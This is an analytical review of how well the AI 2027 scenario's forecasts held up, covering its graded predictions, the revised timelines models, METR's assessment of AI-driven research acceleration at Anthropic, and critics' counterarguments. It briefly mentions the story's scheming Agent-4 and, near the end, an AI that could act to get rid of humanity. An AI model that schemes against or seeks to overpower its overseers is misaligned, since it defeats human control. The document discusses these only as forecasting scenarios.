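A critic made much the same point a few months after the grading. He argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up its own development, and that by the authors' own estimate this was only 17% of what they had predicted. In his view, the 65% headline figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and datacentre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world.

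Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that he had misread the 17%. When they wrote AI 2027, they thought AI was already speeding up research noticeably. METR then ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The authors lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, and by the end of the year they thought it had only just reached their original starting estimate.

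A made-up example shows how this affects a grade. Suppose forecasters believe AI makes research 20% faster today and will make it 50% faster in a year. A year later, they estimate 25%. Measured from their original starting estimate, AI has added 5 of the 30 percentage points they predicted, or 17% of the predicted pace. But if they have also learned that the true starting figure was zero, AI has added 25 points, close to the 30 they predicted. Kokotajlo said something like this had happened. The line had roughly the slope he expected but was lower throughout, he said. The critic corrected his post.

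The reply refutes the claim that progress was six times too slow, but a lower starting level would still delay the scenario. If AI's contribution doubles every five months but started at a quarter of the level AI 2027 assumed, the story is ten months late even though the growth rate is right. The critic was also right that the speed-up matters more than the other measures, because the whole takeoff depends on it. Nobody can observe it directly, however. Lifland called the team's figure an educated guess, and the evidence at the time ranged from METR's finding of a slowdown to a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed.

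Kokotajlo also answered that revenue measures real-world usefulness fairly directly and had overtaken the story. He was right that revenue was ahead, but a company can earn a lot from AIs that help its customers without those AIs doing much for its own research, so revenue can't replace the missing measurement. By November 2026 the comparison had changed again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates that acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the story.

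### Later grades

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to their post that a preliminary analysis of newer data put the pace at about 75%. A month later, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method.

Some of this rise came from changes to the calculation. The team had dropped the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and SWE-bench had been one of the worst results. It had also split the research speed-up into separate estimates for public and internal AIs. There are good reasons to retire a prediction once its date has passed, but the 65% and 70–90% figures are not directly comparable as a result.

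In the August update, the team judged the story's early 2026 chapter, about the automation of coding, very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The largest numerical error was about public attention. The team had expected far more people to be worried about AI, but its chosen opinion survey showed no increase.

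Outsiders have judged the forecast more favorably than the critic did. Todd ranked AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He noted that the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But he relied on the forecasters' own figure of 70–90% for the overall pace.

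In *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), an unaffiliated reader in Hamburg tracked 53 of the story's predictions and counted 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and 22 as still emerging or too early to test. He considered this broadly in line with the authors' 65%, but their figure measures the speed of events rather than the share of predictions that came true, and a forecast could get every event right even if events moved at half the predicted pace. He also found that dangers were arriving before the abilities that were supposed to produce them. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws by itself, about a year before the story gives Agent-2 similar skills.

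### How other forecasters did

The mistakes in AI 2027 look more ordinary beside those of other people who tried to predict 2025. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of that year. It wrote the review with the AI Futures Project and the survey's organisers.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
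| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

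Like AI 2027, these forecasters overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Had they started from the correct figure, $6.4 billion, the tripling that the more optimistic forecasters expected would still have given only about $19 billion. AI 2027 was much closer, underestimating OpenAI's revenue only slightly.

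The participants were not representative of the public. The organisers had recruited them mainly through posts on X and a monthly AI newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. That half predicted 2025 no better than those who expected such machines later, and the small difference between the groups could easily be chance.

### What the early chapters can prove

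Alexander noticed this difficulty soon after publication. In a links post, quoted in a wiki's entry on *AI 2027*, he mentioned a check that found that the story's predictions for August 2025 were coming true in September. But he warned that the early predictions mostly extended existing benchmark trends, while the later ones depend on a more controversial theory about AIs improving themselves. Success with the early ones is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

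Alignment is the most important part of the story and also the hardest to grade. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that benchmarks and revenue can be graded exactly, but nobody can grade whether a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team still can't prove that Agent-4 is scheming when the committee votes on it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also had a lot of room for choice in grading their own forecast. They decided which sentences counted as predictions, which curve represented the time-horizon forecast and how much weight each subject got. They published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and its outcome, so others can redo the calculations, and they often picked the harsher option where their choices affected the headline result. The grading is most useful for detecting that a forecast has gone wrong. If AI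 progress had stalled in 2025, that would have shown up in the grades. Because it didn't stall, AI 2027 remains plausible, as does every other forecast that expected rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

### "He got it all right"

Kokotajlo's record gave readers another reason to trust the scenario. In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, *What 2026 looks like*, "He got it all right," then added "Okay, not literally all" and listed three exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that America would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that an AI would beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The flood of AI propaganda he expected never came.

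*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the essay's predictions for 2022 to 2024. The reviewer chose the predictions, spent about an hour judging them, then changed several scores after consulting Lifland. He found 19 completely right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong. The share that was completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024. This is an excellent result for an essay written more than a year before ChatGPT, though far from "all right", and a decline is to be expected when each year of the story builds on the last.

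Kokotajlo reviewed the essay in June 2026 in an interview for Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier 2026). He had foreseen that language models would first predict text, then chat, then reason in notes to themselves, and then work as agents. He had also got the years roughly right, which he put down partly to luck. As he had predicted, 2026 turned out to be the year of the AI assistant.

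He conceded several misses. The chip shortage didn't ease in 2024, because new factories took longer to build than he had assumed. He had expected companies to train agents on video games, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. He thought he was "probably just wrong" about propaganda, though he suspected that some of it might be going unnoticed. In the essay, the internet splits into political camps, each with its own AI, but nothing like that happened. He had also been too cautious in places, predicting hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users when he now counted billions.

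Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo called this a myth and pointed out that he had correctly predicted no boost to economic growth by 2026. That is a fair defence of the essay, but his clearest mistakes were about factories and politics. The endings of AI 2027 rely heavily on both, with a million new robots a month and governments that AIs can steer.

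There is also a selection effect, since many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and Alexander singled out this essay because it had aged well. Its detail makes pure luck an unlikely explanation, but one success is a small sample. Asked how much the essay's success should raise confidence in AI 2027, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said AI 2027 forecasts fewer years ahead, but its accuracy depends on predicting more technological changes correctly, including AIs that never stop learning, entirely new designs and the intelligence explosion itself.

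## Revising the forecast, 2025 to 2026

By the autumn of 2025, Kokotajlo agreed that events were moving more slowly than in his story. He wrote in November that the team's forecasts had been later than 2027 when *AI 2027* came out and were now a bit later. He usually told people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". That month the team also added its note on modes and medians to *AI 2027*.

In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, Lifland traced his and Kokotajlo's median forecasts for AGI back to 2018. He used a demanding definition of AGI, a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year. It reached 2027 in December 2022 and stayed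 there until early 2025. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. The oldest figures are rough because Lifland inferred the 2070 median from a 30% chance by 2040, and Kokotajlo's answer in November 2020 was about the point of no return, which might not coincide with AGI.

Compared with those swings, the changes in the months after publication were small. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2029 in August 2025, and to 2030 in November. Lifland's moved to 2033 in July, after he corrected the timelines model and METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and to 2035 in November, when he saw early results from the replacement model.

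### The AI Futures Model

The April 2025 simulations stopped at the superhuman coder, and a separate takeoff supplement covered the rest. In December the team replaced them with a single model that runs to superintelligence, and put it on a website where anyone can change the inputs. The announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), warns that only some of the inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

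The new model has a slightly easier first milestone, the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates when it will arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend to the length the forecaster thinks such an AI would need. The old simulation did something similar, but the new one ties the trend to effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The horizon therefore grows more slowly if companies run short of chips, money or researchers, and faster if AIs speed up research.

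After that, the model tracks research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Once an AI matches the best human researcher's taste, it becomes a superhuman AI researcher, and the company no longer needs human researchers. How long this takes depends on how good the AI's taste is when it can first do all the coding, how quickly its taste improves, and how much automated coding alone speeds up the research.

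Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on whether AIs' ability to find new ideas improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of AI capabilities needs 50% more research effort than the last. If the AIs' better research taste also makes each experiment worth 80% more, the next doubling takes only 83% as long, and progress keeps accelerating without any new chips. If it makes each experiment worth only 30% more, the next doubling takes 15% longer, and progress keeps slowing until more chips arrive. The simulations include both outcomes, and in some of them superintelligence follows the superhuman AI researcher within months.

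The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. With all inputs at their medians, the old simulations gave 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder, and the new model gave 2032. Much of the difference came from the speed-up that AIs provide before they can do all the coding. With Lifland's April 2025 figures, this speed-up grew over time and cut 60 months of progress to 31 calendar months. If it had stayed at its starting value of 1.1, the same progress would have taken 57 months. The speed-up still grows in the new model, but by less in these early years.

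According to the December announcement, this better modelling changed the team's views more than new evidence did. The forecast moved later mainly because in April the team had overestimated how much AI would help early on, and only partly because AI had since fallen short of expectations.

Both men adjusted the model's output. Lifland's simulations had a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. He had made the same kind of adjustment in April 2025 and was glad he had. He gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. He also thought the model's takeoff was too slow because the model left out AIs that design chips, build factories and automate the wider economy, so he raised the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence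 within three years from 43% to 60%.

Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model, although it clashed with his intuition that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away. He was unimpressed by talk of the limits of current methods, and compared deep learning to Godzilla smashing through one wall after another. But he did take seriously that AIs can't yet keep learning on the job as people do, and that they need far more data than people. He thought his intuitions were probably wrong, and moved his forecast later.

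### "Delays timeline"

Newspapers noticed the new model. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. In the January post, AI Futures Project said these articles contained substantial errors:

- Several implied that the team had been confident that AGI or another milestone would arrive in 2027.
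- Most compared the old mode, 2027, with a date that the new model produced from median inputs. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median.
- Most took the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, when the default settings used Lifland's inputs.

Mixing up modes and medians makes the change in the forecast look much bigger than it was. A reader who compares 2027, a mode, with Lifland's January 2026 median for AGI sees a delay of about eight years, but Lifland's median had moved by three and a half years. Kokotajlo's had moved by about two and a half.

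The newspapers were right that both men had moved their forecasts later. The team was also partly to blame for the confusion. It conceded in its post that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and the website now shows Kokotajlo's forecast by default. Mostly, though, the forecasters had found a flaw in their own calculation, while the stories suggested that a prophecy had failed.

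### Back towards 2027

Three months later, the forecast dates began to move earlier instead. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

METR had released revised time-horizon measurements with a steeper trend, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, had kept up with it. Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore adopted shorter doubling times, which account for much of the change. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him and not because of a measurement. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new estimate of four months per doubling.

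Kokotajlo and colleagues also had evidence that didn't depend on METR. Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies whom the team respected still expected automated research sooner than the team did, and said so in private as well as in public. The team gave these views only a little weight, since plenty of other researchers expected it later. But they argued that if nobody at the companies had thought coding could be fully automated by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

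By August the team had decided that time horizons were a poor basis for the whole forecast. Nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and people who disagree about superexponential growth get very different dates from the same measurements. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two methods. One used AI companies' revenue. The other, which the team preferred, used coding speed-up, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI.

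In its simple form, the coding method needs three numbers. Let u₀ be today's speed-up, u₁ the speed-up from an automated coder, and d the time in which the AI's contribution, the speed-up minus one, doubles. If the contribution keeps doubling at that rate, the wait is

t = d × log₂((u₁ − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the contribution, which is the speed-up minus 1. The contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. On these estimates, the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

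Estimates of the current speed-up varied widely. METR had measured speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought these were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study where they might have to work without it. In April, Anthropic's staff had put their own average at 4. The formula gives spring 2029 with a starting figure of 1.2, and autumn 2027 with 4. The doubling time is just as uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff showed the speed-up rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling every two months, but the second survey covered an unusually capable model. Adjusting for that gave a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Plan A co-author Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the growth was slower.

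The revenue method relies on the observation that the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder, then work out when the index will reach the corresponding score. The December announcement had tried a cruder version that simply extended the growth in revenue. If the $20 billion that leading companies were then earning kept growing 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters admitted that there was something silly about this, since every other fast-growing technology business has eventually levelled off.

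All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck by this and became somewhat more confident, pointing out that he had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the results. But the same few people chose all the inputs, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple coding method before choosing his inputs for the full one.

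In the full model, the doubling time for coding speed-up shrinks as AIs take over more of the work. Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple formula suggests. Lifland's was January 2030, and Brendan Halstead, publishing a forecast for the first time, chose January 2029. Their ranges overlapped heavily. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027 and a 10% chance of one arriving after April 2030, while Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070.

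In August the team also specified that its forecasts applied only if AI progressed as fast as was technically feasible. It had never made clear whether its earlier dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and its members had assumed different things. The change makes the newer dates a little earlier than a forecast of what will actually happen, and it makes small differences from the older dates hard to interpret.

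### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. One researcher said that some ideas used to take a day or two just to code and get running, and that with AI he was willing to try more of them. Others handed agents as many as ten ideas at once. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

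METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings, the score of Anthropic's best models rose by about 15 points per year until October 2025 and by about 29 points per year afterwards. The new pace was 1.9 times the old one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025.

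The estimate depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tests had clear right answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

Five days later the AI Futures Project published a new forecast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimates implied that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. A simple calculation gives about the same figure. If the pace was 1.9 times the historical one and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI alone was 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. If the true pace was 1.4, the same share would give only 1.3, and if it was 1.1, AI would have sped up progress very little.

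For overall progress to speed up by a factor of 1.7, researchers would have to work much more than 1.7 times as fast, because research also depends on computing power, which AI can't speed up in the same way. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the probability of AI speeding up progress this much by November at less than 4%.

### "Five months ahead"

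To compare this with the story, the team adjusted its model until it roughly reproduced the events of AI 2027, then checked when the speed-up reached 1.7. 凤凰网 reports that this happened around April 2027 in the adjusted model, so in this one respect reality was about five months ahead of the story.

That lead depends on how one converts the story's numbers. AI 2027's threefold speed-up in January 2027 applies only to algorithms, so it would double the overall pace. An overall speed-up of 1.7 would come slightly earlier, in late 2026, which puts reality roughly level with the story. The team's later date makes sense if a better algorithm can't improve a model until the next training run, a delay the team had built into its own forecasting model in August. That assumption is realistic, but it produces most of the five-month lead.

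The team then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AIs' research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
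| Tom Davidson's simple model of an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The earliest date comes from running the existing model many times and discarding every run that doesn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, AIs tend to have unusually good research taste, typically matching a median human researcher's by September 2026. AI's help also keeps growing in these runs, which most of the simpler methods leave out. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

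All the authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. They gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. On X, Kokotajlo wrote that he felt frightened, sad and angry.

The table tracks each person's median separately for each milestone. The April 2026 figures for TED-AI are approximate because the team reported only that the medians had moved by about a year and a half.

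| Forecaster and milestone | April 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, TED-AI | 2028 | 2030 | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | – | – |
| Lifland, TED-AI | 2031 | 2035 | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | – | – |
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | – | – | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | – |
| Lifland, automated coder | – | – | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | – |
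| Halstead, automated coder | – | – | – | – | January 2029 | – |
| Kokotajlo, superhuman AI researcher | – | – | – | – | End of 2028 | By the end of 2027 |
| Lifland, superhuman AI researcher | – | – | – | – | – | By the end of 2027 |

Lifland changed his mind the most. In August he thought there was about an even chance that companies would have an automated coder by the start of 2030. Three months later he expected an AI that could also replace the companies' researchers, and he expected it two years before that date.

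The forecasters published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would change the main conclusions. They also tried to work out why the AI Futures Model had been so wrong, but couldn't reach a firm answer.

The evidence for the 1.7 is weaker than the evidence for the 1.9. A published curve shows Anthropic's scores rising faster, but much less public evidence supports the estimate that AI caused 80% of the increase. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the removed material also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The few people who saw it call their own figure a guess, and outsiders have to trust their judgement because they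 can't check the data.

When a measurement contradicts a forecast this badly, either could be wrong. Suppose METR's evidence is ten times more likely if the speed-up is at least 1.7 than if it is lower. Someone who had given a speed-up that large a 4% probability should then raise it only to 29%. The team had good reason to raise it further, since its model was built on guesses and METR had access to information from inside the company, but the February 2027 result assumes the 1.7 is correct.

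The authors also urged AI companies to pause, or at least slow down a lot, and asked governments to follow with an international agreement. If that happens, the forecast will no longer apply, and its accuracy can't be tested.

### Reasons to expect it later

Not everyone was as surprised by METR's findings, or as persuaded by the new dates. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing for months. He hadn't expected the findings to surprise so many people, including Greenblatt, who had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If the lower estimate of 1.4 for Anthropic's pace is right, the part due to AI is close to the top of Greenblatt's range, which leaves a much smaller gap to explain.

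A week after the forecast, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the default, and he advised against any plan that would fail if it took longer. He also thought it was a clear mistake to give that date no real chance.

Tadepalli (2026) made a more detailed case in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli had written an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, but came to doubt how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive would naturally give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of computing power for experiments makes overall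 progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before.

The argument does have that gap, but on these figures it explains only part of the difference. Dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.5 for AI and everything else. Experimental computing power would need to have grown considerably faster than that to matter as much as AI, which is what Tadepalli expects.

Tadepalli also doubted Anthropic employees' claims, made in informal Slack polls, that AI made them up to 12 times faster. In Greenblatt's model, even a sevenfold speed-up of researchers' work makes overall progress only about 1.6 times as fast, so the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 seems to require a speed-up of at least that size. But if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers rather than give up its best models. Tadepalli suspected that few people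 there would agree to that.

OpenAI had asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculated that these answers imply researchers working about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress speeding up by 10–12%. These figures measure the gain over an older AI rather than over no AI, and OpenAI may have gained less from AI than Anthropic. Even so, people are less likely to answer carelessly when asked what they would give up than when asked how many times faster they feel.

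Tadepalli also objected to the assumption that a superhuman AI researcher would soon match experts in every other field. It might need data that only years of work in those fields can provide. METR studied the automation of AI research but didn't test this assumption. People who doubted AI 2027 for this reason have no cause to change their minds, and the 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 relies on the same assumption.

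Tadepalli thought Google DeepMind's recovery also counted against a large effect from AI. Six months earlier, DeepMind's best public model had been far weaker than its rivals', but its new Gemini models, Carbon and Neon, were doing very well on benchmarks. The company's results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic. If better internal AIs kept a company in front, DeepMind should have been falling further behind. Tadepalli granted that DeepMind's internal models were probably still behind, so the public results may understate the gap.

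In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the forecasts with data on how AIs perform in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons in AI 2027 were more than 110 times as long as those the companies observed. A factor of 110 is almost seven doublings, or more than two years of progress if each doubling takes four months.

Lifland had always expected real work to be harder than METR's tasks, which is one reason he originally asked for a ten-year horizon. A fixed ratio between the two wouldn't weaken his forecast much. But Naam found that the gap was widening, and OpenAI's real-world horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than the one in the story. If this continues, progress on benchmarks will overstate how close AIs are to doing research alone. METR's index consists mostly of benchmarks, so this is a problem for the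 November forecast too.

### Alexander's own dates

Scott Alexander published his forecast on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, between the team's April and August updates and well before METR's assessment. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave a 25% chance of it by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He assumed that no catastrophe or international pause would interfere.

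He thought AI was already clever enough in one sense, since it could answer questions about quantum physics that most office workers couldn't. But it still got confused, made things up, didn't understand its situation and was bad at acting on its own. METR's time horizons suggested that it might overcome these limitations towards the early end of his range. It might take longer if AIs never learned to remember things properly, if computing power ran short around 2028, or if the best human work provided too few examples to learn from. He left some chance for dates after 2045 mostly in case he was "fundamentally wrong about everything".

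Alexander sided with Lifland over Kokotajlo but was more cautious than Lifland. Lifland's median for TED-AI, which has to match the top experts at virtually everything, was then around mid-2033. Alexander's median for AI that can do 90% of office jobs, an easier milestone, was later than that.

Alexander's claim that he hadn't changed his mind since AI 2027 is only partly right. He had always expected things to take longer than Kokotajlo did, but at launch his median for the intelligence explosion was in the later 2020s or early 2030s. By June 2026 he didn't expect even AGI until 2034, with AIs that surpass human geniuses about four years after that. Different definitions may explain some of the change, but he seems to have moved later along with the rest of the team in 2025, and his forecast came too early to reflect the events that moved the team back toward earlier dates.

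The path he thought most likely had AGI arriving in 2031, three years before his median. AIs would take over more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. Around the same time, companies would develop an AI that could achieve a century of technological progress in a year if given laboratories and factories. Humans would keep a realistic chance of stopping an AI that wanted to get rid of them until the late 2030s or early 2040s. In the race ending of AI 2027, they have probably lost that chance by the end of December 2027.

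This slower path leaves much more time to act. Alexander put the chance that America and China would agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return at about 40%, and the chance of AI destroying humanity at about 20%. He and Kokotajlo disagreed about the danger as well as the date. Kokotajlo's 2024 figure was 70%, though it also covered catastrophic harm short of extinction.
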